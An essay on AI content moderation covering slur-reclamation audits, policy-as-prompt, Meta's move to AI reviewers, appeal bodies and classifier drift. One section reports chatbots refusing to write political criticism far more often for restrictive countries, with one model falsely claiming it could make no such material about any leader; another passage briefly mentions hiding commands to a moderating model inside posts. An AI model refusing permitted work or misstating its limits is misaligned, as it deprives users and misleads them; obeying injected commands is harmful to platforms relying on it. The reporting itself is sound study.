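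Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether language models can tell reclaimed uses of slurs from derogatory ones. They used 300 English-language posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the targeted group had labelled each post. They had to assume that the poster also belonged to the group, then decide whether the poster was reclaiming the slur. By majority vote, they classified about 59 per cent of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

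Chance and Chang gave the posts to eight systems. Four were general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. The others were specialised safety classifiers: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. For comparison, Chance and Chang also tested Perspective API, an older Google tool that many websites have used to score comments for toxicity.

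Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Across all three slurs, the systems' kappa with the communities' majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the slur against women. On the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero, and the highest score was 0.04.

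Much of this would not have shown up in accuracy figures. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would be correct on 59 per cent of them but have a kappa of 0. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat 59 per cent, and only after the researchers gave them written definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

### What the definitions changed

The definitions described a slur as reclaimed when it expressed pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and as derogatory when it was disparaging. Chance and Chang gave this kind of guidance to the six systems that could accept it. Four improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat, another general-purpose model, got worse.

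Some of the improvements came from a general reduction in flagging rather than from better separation of reclaimed and derogatory language. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks a policy. When the researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts, so lower probabilities improved its results, much as a higher threshold would have done, but also made it more likely to miss real abuse.

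The effect on the systems' explanations was easier to see. Explanations written without definitions cited details such as emoji, hashtags or a playful tone. When the instructions included definitions, the explanations repeated words like "identity" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer instructions, became one of the most characteristic words in the reasons given for calling a post derogatory. A moderator who read such an explanation might think the model had applied the definition carefully, when it had mainly repeated its words.

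The audit has some weaknesses. The annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, but the short instructions did not tell the models to assume this. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the models answering a different question, and some of the improvement may come from the longer instructions, which included that assumption. WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so its complete failure on social media posts is less surprising. The general-purpose models were also old by November 2026, and newer ones might do better.

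A better model would still lack information about who wrote the post. Information is also missing from the blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a fox, but a sharper photograph could supply it. To learn about the writer, a platform would have to ask its users about their race or sexuality, or guess, and many people would reasonably object to either.

### Giving the policy to a language model

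Companies increasingly moderate speech by giving a language model a written policy and asking it to classify posts by that policy, a method researchers call policy-as-prompt. The method is appealing because it makes rules easier to change. To allow reclaimed slurs, for example, a platform with an ordinary trained classifier has to relabel thousands of examples and retrain it, whereas a platform using policy-as-prompt can add a sentence to the policy. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) accept in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this promises quick adaptation to new harms, new laws or changing social norms, although writing and testing the new sentence still takes time.

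They raise two technical objections. The first is that models do not follow instructions reliably enough to guarantee the result, and people can exploit this, for instance by hiding a command to the moderating model inside a post. The second is that the platform's policy is only one layer of instructions. The company that built the model has usually added its own, which take priority, so the model might still restrict frank discussion of drugs on a platform that wants to permit it.

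Their other objections concern a forum's volunteer moderators. By arguing over difficult posts, the volunteers learn what their rules mean and notice when a rule no longer suits the members. They lose that practice if a model makes the decisions. They may also start rewriting rules to suit the model, and some may keep the prompt secret to make the model harder to evade. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators, partly because a model can't take responsibility for removing someone's post.

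They offer arguments rather than an experiment, and some also apply to the alternatives. Human moderators misread policies too, and a trained classifier is no easier to hold responsible. Their point about volunteers seems stronger, because it would hold even if the model made no mistakes. It matters less on a platform where paid contractors apply rules they didn't help write.

Part of the technical problem may be that policies leave too much out. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, kept the official policy unchanged and used between 240 and 480 labelled examples to learn a "playbook" of extra rules. Correcting errors one at a time is risky because a rule that lets people quote slurs would protect a journalist but might also protect someone who quotes a slur to endorse it. So each rule states when it does not apply, the model checks exceptions before violations,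 and the method tracks which correct decisions each new rule turns into errors.

The playbooks improved results on two collections of offensive posts and one of unfair contract terms. A measure of accuracy that weights every category equally rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and false positives for protected groups fell by up to 24.1 percentage points. This suggests that policy-as-prompt can work much better with the playbooks' extra rules than with a bare policy. But those rules come from the labelled examples, so users who read only the official policy won't see where the boundary lies.

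### Meta's change of reviewers

The largest test of this kind of moderation is under way at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its human reviewers. The company said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against the loss of an account.

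Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers.

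In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the change had been a mess, as summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams, according to them, had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average, while finding 10 per cent more violations.

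Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on posts in English and 20 on posts in Swahili. If AI makes 47 mistakes in English and 40 in Swahili, the total falls by 13 per cent while the number in Swahili doubles. Meta has not published figures that would show whether anything like this has happened. The employees are anonymous, and each sees only part of a very large system.

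The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But more people may have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known, and the totals do not show how many accounts Meta removed by mistake or whether AI was responsible.

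### Accurate by whose rules?

Meta's figure of 13 per cent measures how well the systems apply the company's policy, not whether the policy is good. In January 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct to allow people to allege that others are mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender. Removing a post that called gay people mentally ill, which the old rules required, then became a mistake. A classifier could score perfectly under either version, but its score should not reassure people who think that version is wrong.

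The distinction also affects how to read Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs, because it measured agreement with communities. Llama Guard 3 defines hate to include content that demeans or dehumanises people. A woman who affectionately calls her friend by a slur does neither, so the system misapplies the policy if it flags her post as hate. ShieldGemma's policy explicitly forbids racial slurs, though it allows positive references to a group. If ShieldGemma flags a reclaimed racial slur, it may be applying its policy correctly, in which case the community's objection is to the policy itself.

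More training, clearer instructions or an appeal can correct a decision that breaks a company's policy. If the decision follows the policy, the company needs a different remedy, because an appeal to a reviewer who applies the same policy will only confirm it.

### Speech that a chatbot won't write

A chatbot that refuses to write something also draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable speech, before anyone can read it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined where that line falls for criticism of governments. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

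For each place, the Board asked every model for seven things, including a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, about four targets such as the national leader or the government as a whole. It repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. The models refused to write critical flyers and limericks 14 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. Other requests showed no such gap. The models declined to give a political opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups, and they refused nearly all requests for material about violence.

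The averages do not show how widely the models differed. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16 per cent of these requests for permissive places and 59 per cent for restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles III, but none of the five about Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the false statement that it could not make such material about any political leader.

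The Oversight Board does not know what caused the gap. The models may have absorbed it from their training data, or developers may have introduced it, deliberately or not. Caution about the user's safety may also explain it. Insulting the king of Thailand can lead to 15 years in prison, and someone who wants a flyer for a protest in Thailand may well be there. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but their wording didn't indicate that. Safety is a weaker reason for refusing a limerick, and the models did refuse limericks less often than flyers. Taiwan protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, so it doesn't fit the pattern of restrictive laws.

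To count the refusals, the Board built its own classifier using a form of policy-as-prompt, in which its staff wrote criteria for each type of request and a language model applied them. The Board had to rule on some cases; for example, it counted a limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal. The model matched the human verdict on 97 per cent of 390 test responses. This task was much easier than deciding whether a slur is an insult, because the reviewers had agreed almost perfectly on what a refusal was.

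## Who should set the boundary?

When nearly everyone would classify an item the same way, it makes little difference who writes the definition. For a shared cat or a reclaimed slur it can make all the difference. Lawmakers, experts, the company that runs the classifier, its users, the people it classifies and the general public all have some claim to decide. (Whether an AI could do the job is a separate matter.)

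### Lawmakers, experts and companies

Legislatures have the best claim to impose a boundary on people who disagree with it, because voters can replace the legislators. But laws are slow and general, and no parliament could rule on every new kind of spam, so legislators leave most of the work to others. According to a European Commission figure that Stieffatre cites in Agence Europe, 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the companies' own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. Political speech raises a further objection, because governments have an interest in which criticism of them counts as unacceptable.

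Experts know the consequences of each kind of error. A toxicologist can tell a parks service how much poison a red kangaroo tolerates, and a weed scientist can estimate how many seeds an amaranth will drop. But their training does not cover how many kangaroos it is acceptable to shoot for each cat. The people who know most about a device may also have built it, as with the Felixer.

The company has the data about errors and can correct some of them within hours. It also has the right to choose many of its own categories. A knitting forum may hide posts about football, and a member who dislikes the rule can find another forum. Leaving Facebook is harder because it means leaving everyone who stays there. A large platform therefore has power over people who can't vote it out or easily go elsewhere, and it gains or loses money depending on where the boundary lies.

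### What users can decide for themselves

People who disagree about which comments are offensive can each have a different filter. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) measured how much people disagree. They recruited 17,280 American adults through a crowdwork site and asked each to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". They collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments, and all five raters agreed on only 15 per cent of them. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline comments, so people probably disagree less about ordinary conversation.

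The researchers then estimated how each trait affected the odds that someone would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
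| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen toxic content online | Has not | 0.78 |

If someone would flag 30 per cent of comments, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person, whose odds of flagging a comment are 1.64 times as high, would flag about 41 per cent. Conservatives and liberals barely differed, which is surprising given how bitterly American politicians argue about moderation.

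Kumar and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each person in Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer. With one threshold for everybody, its decisions matched what people wanted to see 37 per cent of the time. Personal thresholds raised the average to 68 per cent. Group thresholds helped much less. Setting one for each age group raised the figure to 44 per cent, and setting them by LGBTQ+ status or political attitude brought no improvement.

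The jump from 37 to 68 per cent makes personal thresholds look better than they are. The reported figures imply that people wanted to hide only about a third of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been correct about two-thirds of the time. The shared threshold did so badly because the researchers chose it with a measure that gives more weight to catching unwanted comments than to leaving harmless ones visible. They also appear to have tested each personal threshold on the same comments they used to choose it. The study provides much stronger evidence that people disagree than that a slider would satisfy them.

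Some platforms have since given users more control than a slider offers. Bluesky, a social network, has let users subscribe to independent labelling services since 2024. For each label, users can choose to hide the posts, see them with a warning or see them as normal. The company still removes some material for everyone.

A platform has to set some boundary itself, because a personal filter only protects people from what they would otherwise see. Suppose a post gives a woman's home address and urges readers to frighten her. She can hide the post, but the readers most likely to turn up at her door will leave it visible. Hiding it may even make her less safe, since she won't know to expect them. When participants in the study did not want to see a comment themselves, 70 per cent of the time they also thought it should not be online at all. Some were perhaps thinking of the people it might harm,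 and others may just have disliked it. However, 30 per cent of participants would not have had a platform remove any of the comments they saw.

Other operators should also have less freedom to set the boundary alone when the harm would fall on other people. A grower who spares a field pansy mostly risks their own wheat, but one who lets Palmer amaranth go to seed creates work for the neighbours. A landholder who arms a Felixer could kill somebody else's pet. An army choosing its own threshold for an attack is the extreme case, since nearly all the harm from a false positive falls on other people.

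### Choosing the jury

The people a classifier judges bear most of the harm from false positives, and they often know things that outsiders miss. A gay man, for example, may know that a friend who greets him with a slur means no insult. But the people being judged also have a stake in the result, which is why nobody would let spammers define spam, even though they know a great deal about it.

It can also be unclear whom to ask, because a hate speech classifier affects both the people who write posts and the people hurt by insults it misses. LGBTQ+ people are in both groups, since they are targets of insults and a classifier may remove their friendly posts.

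*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that makes the operator specify whose judgement counts. The system learns how each annotator rates comments, rather than learning the majority label, and predicts how that person would rate a new one. The operator chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators who fit the description and predicts each one's rating, then repeats this with other suitable annotators and combines the results into a verdict. The operator can see which jurors would dissent, and can use a different jury for each subject, such as one with more religious members for comments about religion.

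Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the annotators of the dataset, which came from Kumar and colleagues. Only about 1 per cent of the dataset's participants were non-binary, so even a few seats would have produced a large multiple. The moderators' juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

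That figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts are better, because the moderators and the original annotators disagreed about the standard itself. The system predicted individual ratings more accurately than a conventional model, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05. An error of 0.62 can still reverse a close verdict.

An operator who wants a particular verdict can also look for a jury that will deliver it. The software makes this easier because it can find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. Gordon and colleagues recommend the method for "a well-intentioned actor", which is a lot to assume. Simulated jurors also cannot listen to one another and change their minds, as real jurors are supposed to do.

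Later research raises a doubt about filling seats by demographic group. In 2023 Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues used the same ratings to predict how individual annotators would label comments, and found that adding the annotators' demographic details did not significantly improve the predictions. This supports Gordon and colleagues' decision to model individuals, but it also suggests that knowing three seats are held by parents tells an operator little about how those three will vote. Others have extended the idea to language models under the name "pluralistic alignment", which includes models that an operator can steer towards a chosen group's views.

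### Asking the public

A panel that resembles the whole population includes senders and readers, cat owners and birdwatchers, so no single interest should dominate it. But few members can spend long on the details, and whoever organises the panel chooses the question.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trains them partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to draw up an alternative from public input, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The organisers kept statements supported by both of the opinion groups that the software identified, and reworded them as principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with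 those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. They performed about equally well in language and mathematics, so public input did not make the model noticeably less capable, at least at that size. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two models had similar political leanings.

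Selecting for agreement is a poor way to settle a contested boundary, though. Anthropic left out statements that divided the two groups, such as one asking AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Many morally loaded boundaries divide people in the same way. A principle that everyone accepts, such as impartiality, doesn't determine whether a given post is abuse.

In 2024, Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from the experiment and used it for its Claude 3 models. The much longer constitution it published in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for models and changed some of the rules in response. Each company decided which of the public's answers to use.

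Meta's Community Notes also depend on agreement. Volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta was testing the system in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. Its Oversight Board warned that the notes were not a sufficient substitute.

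### An appeal body that the company pays for

The Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to limit the power of a company that sets its own boundaries. It took its first cases in 2020. Its 21 members can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has to comply. They can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse.

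*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. Some of these moved a category boundary that affected many people. Meta used to treat the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", as praise for terrorism whenever it appeared near the name of a person or group that Meta considered dangerous, and no other word led to more removals. The Board objected that people also use the word in news reports and in mourning, and Meta accepted most of its advice. Afterwards, the number of daily posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.

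The Board can't do much for individual users. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* counts just over 200 published decisions in five years, some of which took most of a year. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that people in the European Union contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, told Platformer that single rulings matter mainly as a way to influence wider problems.

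Meta keeps control of the rules, which limits the Oversight Board's influence. When Meta relaxed its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, the announcement surprised the Board, according to Platformer. A divided Board later upheld Meta's decisions to leave up anti-trans posts in two cases. The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2023 it asked for a way to measure how well the company protects elections. Shortly before the American midterms, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still published only counts of activity, such as the number of accounts removed. The complaint came after Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president.

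Meta also funds the Board through a trust. It cannot take back money it has already committed, so it can't punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling, but it can decline to pay more. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members that it might stop after 2028. In May, Reuters reported a further $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, less than half of the $30 million a year that Meta had promised in 2024.

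Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, told Platformer that this arrangement makes members less willing to push back, because many of them do not want to lose a comfortable salary. She cited no ruling as evidence, and Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful independence. The arrangement might have more effect on which issues the Board avoids than on how it rules. Platformer lists several scandals at Meta in 2025 on which the Board had made no statement, including one over chatbots that the company allowed to hold "sensual" conversations with children.

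European law offers a different model under the Digital Services Act, which lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 10,200 decisions in a year, about fifty times what the Oversight Board published in five years. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases in which it could see the content. This isn't the platforms' general error rate, because people mostly appeal when they expect to win. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content and the Centre found for the user by default. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and it judges only whether a platform followed the platform's own policy. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes that the Centre began with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, so it isn't entirely free of Meta's money either.

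### Who counts as a researcher?

Some requests look identical whether the person making them is honest or not. A criminal and a security engineer may both ask a chatbot for code that breaks into a server. A company can ask who is making the request instead of studying the request more closely.

In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic approves applicants according to its view of who is a legitimate researcher, so it has added a second morally loaded category, one that applies to people.

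The case for vetting applicants is that a credential supplies information the request lacks. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the code and 100 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone turns away 9,900 honest people, and helping everyone assists 100 criminals. If the company vets applicants and approves 7,000 honest people and five criminals, it turns away only 2,900 honest people. No threshold on the text could achieve that if the requests are word for word the same.

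Those 2,900 people are unlikely to be a random selection. A student or a freelancer who looks for software flaws at home may have no organisation to apply through, and a small laboratory abroad may be harder to check than a large American one. An employee of an approved company can still misuse the model. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to approve large customers and might be tempted to refuse researchers who want to expose faults in its products, although there is no evidence that it has.

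Doctors need credentials too, but a legislature decides which drugs require a prescription, a licensing board decides who may prescribe them, and a doctor who loses a licence can go to court. Google's verified-sender programme for political email relies partly on a public credential, since campaigns must register with an election authority. Anthropic, by contrast, both writes the criteria for Mythos and judges the applicants. Oversight Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos have argued that AI companies should have independent and representative overseers who apply external standards. Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed the proposal in *Scaling Laws* in August. Such an overseer could hear appeals from researchers whom Anthropic turned down.

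### Dividing the job

No candidate is good at every part of the job, but the parts can go to different people. Writing the definition mostly takes legitimacy, because no measurement can settle it. Setting the threshold takes competence, because somebody has to measure the errors at each setting. The default, meaning what happens in doubt or when nobody acts, should come from someone who gains nothing from doubtful cases. One way to divide the three running cases would be this:

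| | Definition | Threshold | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds | The grower, except for species the law protects or bans | The grower, using error rates from independent tests | A conservation agency, for plants the software can't identify |
| Combatants | Treaties and courts | Officers outside the unit that wants the targets, within a limit set by the legislature | Treaties |
| Unwanted speech | The legislature for illegal speech, the platform for the rest | Users for what they see, the platform for removals | An outside appeal body |

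The division suits weeds best, because the grower who makes a bad choice suffers most of the harm. Something similar already exists for feral cats. The Australian government wrote a definition for its plan, and the parks service in New South Wales insisted on the stricter setting. But a Felixer can't detect ownership, so the ranger who positions it partly decides which cats count as feral. Anyone who chooses a proxy for something a classifier can't observe has similar power.

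For combatants, the division is mainly formal. The Protocol supplies the definition and the default, which is to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, but the army interprets the definition, sets the threshold and keeps the records. If +972 Magazine's account of Lavender is right, the number of targets grew when the army chose a broader meaning of "operative". Having another officer set the threshold would achieve little if both officers answer to the same commander. A legislature could appoint an inspector with access to secret error rates, but the public could not check the inspector's work, and the civilians most likely to be killed by mistake usually cannot vote in the attacking country.

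Another weakness, seen in speech moderation, is that whoever controls the threshold can undo the definition. Suppose a platform's policy protects satire, and its users post 1,000 satirical messages that a classifier might label as abuse. If 40 of them score above 0.9 and 300 score above 0.6, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 removes another 260, even though the policy hasn't changed. The policy's writers could prevent this by adding a limit, such as allowing the platform to remove at most 5 per cent of satire by mistake. That seems worth doing, but they would then be setting part of the threshold, and they would need error rates of the kind that the Oversight Board has struggled to get from Meta. A platform can also override the default, since Appeals Centre Europe decides for the user when a platform sends nothing, but the platform is free to ignore the result.

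Policy-as-prompt makes it harder to separate the definition, the threshold and the default. A model that only answers "remove" or "keep" has no visible threshold for anyone to set. The platform could ask it for a probability instead, but that number may be badly calibrated. The prompt often contains both the definition and the instructions for doubtful cases, so an employee with permission to edit it can quickly change all three.

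## How does a boundary move without anyone deciding to move it?

A boundary can move while the written policy stays the same and nobody intends a change, unlike when an employee rewrites a moderation prompt and knows that the rule has changed.

### Six causes

The items themselves may change, which engineers call data drift. If two wet years bring many more kangaroos to a site, a Felixer on the same setting will fire at more of them for each cat it hits. Milder changes may matter little. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that a threshold fixed beforehand behaved nearly as it had before after moderate changes to the proportions of categories in several test collections, including one of hate speech.

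In concept drift, the item stays the same but its correct label changes, as when a newsletter becomes spam because its subscriber has tired of it. Words also change meaning. "Spastic" was a medical term in Britain before it became a playground insult, and the Spastics Society, a charity for people with cerebral palsy, renamed itself Scope in 1994. A classifier trained on British newspapers from 1960 would treat the word as harmless. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) simulates concept drift by moving the star rating at which a review counts as positive, so that three-star reviews change label. Every method tested for estimating the share of positive reviews did worse as the cut-off moved further. The text of a review could not reveal that the labelling rule had changed.

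The people who judge the items may change their standard, often without noticing, which is called criteria drift. An annotator who accepted sarcastic remarks in January may flag them in March under the same instructions, after weeks of reading abuse.

People also change their behavior to escape a classifier. When filters began to count suspicious words, spammers misspelled those words and padded their messages with ordinary prose. Some social media users write "unalive" instead of "kill" because they expect platforms to hide posts about death. Fighters who learn that an army tracks phones can leave theirs at home. The classifier then catches fewer of its intended targets, while innocent people who show the old signs still trigger it.

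A boundary can move when a company replaces the model behind a classifier but keeps the threshold. If the old model gave a sarcastic post a score of 0.77 and the new one gives it 0.83, a classifier that removes posts scoring above 0.8 will now remove it. New instructions can also move the boundary. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent policy update by telling an automated judge to "always choose the lower" of two neighbouring scores when in doubt. The model and its scale from 0 to 4 stayed the same, so anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the answers had got worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to record which model, rules and threshold produced each decision, because otherwise they can't trace a change to its cause.

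A classifier's own decisions can also become its next training data. Suppose a spam filter wrongly hides 100 copies of a charity's newsletter, and readers move five back to their inboxes. If the provider counts the other 95 as spam when it retrains the filter, the next version will probably hide more copies, and fewer readers will have a chance to object. Lenders have a similar problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. If an army records everyone it kills as a combatant, software trained on those records will treat past mistakes as correct examples.

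### When blue dots become rare

Criteria drift can result from successful moderation. Once a platform has removed most of its worst abuse, its moderators mostly review milder posts, which may begin to look worse than they used to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

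In the first study, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, for half a second each and judged whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 6 per cent by the 351st dot and stayed there. The first group judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. The second group called more of the in-between dots blue, including shades they had earlier judged not to be blue.

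The researchers then varied the design. The numbers of students include the comparison groups.

| Study | What the students judged | What the researchers changed | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dots | Blue fell from 50% to 6% | 21 |
| 2 | Dots | They warned students that blue would become less common | 39 |
| 3 | Dots | They asked some students to be consistent, and offered some of those a prize | 91 |
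| 4 | Dots | For some students, blue fell suddenly | 37 |
| 5 | Dots | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | 22 |
| 6 | Faces | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 48 |
| 7 | Research proposals | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 84 |

The category widened in every study except the fifth, where blue dots became more common and students called fewer of the in-between dots blue. Warnings did not stop the widening, and neither did a sudden fall in the number of blue dots.

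The boundary shifted less when students could win money for being consistent. In the third study, the researchers offered $10 to each of the five most consistent students. Relative to students who saw a steady share of blue dots, the estimated shift was 22.0 for students with no special instructions and 15.3 for those who could win the prize. (The units have no everyday meaning, so only the comparison matters.) The estimate was 27.8 for students who were asked to be consistent but offered no prize, so the request alone did not help.

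The seventh study comes closest to a morally loaded boundary. Students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. Online raters had already judged how ethical each proposal was. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

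These experiments show inconsistency but not which judgement was right, because an in-between dot has no correct label. Inconsistency is sometimes harmless. Levari and colleagues accept that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, and Big Think reports Gilbert's example of an emergency room, where a broken arm can become the most urgent case on a quiet night. But a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A moderator whose judgement shifts in this way could remove a post in September that they would have left up in March.

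### Later tests

Reuell's *The Problem with Solving Problems* quotes Gilbert as saying that awareness of the effect is not enough to prevent it and that "no one yet knows" what would. Feedback is part of the answer. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) gave 60 people online a similar dot task and cut the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the original study. When the computer told them after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue.

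Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are pressing "blue" less often and correct for it, whereas people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false positives and become more cautious. Moderators rarely find out immediately whether they were right. Much of the feedback they do get probably comes from appeals against removals, which can reveal false positives but not missed abuse.

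Feedback can therefore reverse the shift. Airport screeners and radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had novices and medical professionals look for abnormal blood cells as the share of these cells fell from 50 to 20 per cent. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal. Without it, they changed little or not at all. The researchers describe the widening effect as "more inconsistent and weaker" than the opposite effect.

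Attempts to repeat the original findings have had mixed results. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours. On FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* page, a researcher wrote in March 2026 that a student's attempt to replicate the first study online had failed. A 2022 study of 419 young women found that they judged more in-between bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated it with 201 women and found no significant effect, probably because the design included too few pictures of the bodies whose classification was most likely to shift. None of these studies repeated the one on research proposals, so the evidence is much better for colours than for ethical judgements.

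The reason for the widening is also uncertain. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also included more extreme examples. This suggests that people judge each item against the range they have recently seen. If so, showing moderators an occasional example of severe abuse might help keep their judgement of mild cases consistent.

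Albrecht and Spektor also trained a neural network on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network favoured the common one and recognised only 61 per cent of the rare items. Their network was tiny, but any classifier trained to make as few errors as possible should show the same tendency. As abuse becomes rarer on a platform, the human annotators might therefore widen the category while the software narrows it.

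Whether a shift is a mistake depends on why the case is doubtful. Suppose a blurred night photograph fits a cat and a fox equally well. If half the animals at the site are cats, the chance that this one is a cat is 50 per cent. If only 6 per cent are cats, the chance is 6 per cent, and a ranger should call fewer blurred animals cats. But someone who can see a dot clearly learns nothing more about its colour from knowing how common blue dots are.

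Language models also shift their answers when told how common a category is. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models without the usual final stages of training moved their answers in the right direction, but only by 6 to 51 per cent of the ideal amount. A remark in a moderation prompt that abuse is rare might therefore move the boundary, even if its writer meant it only as background.

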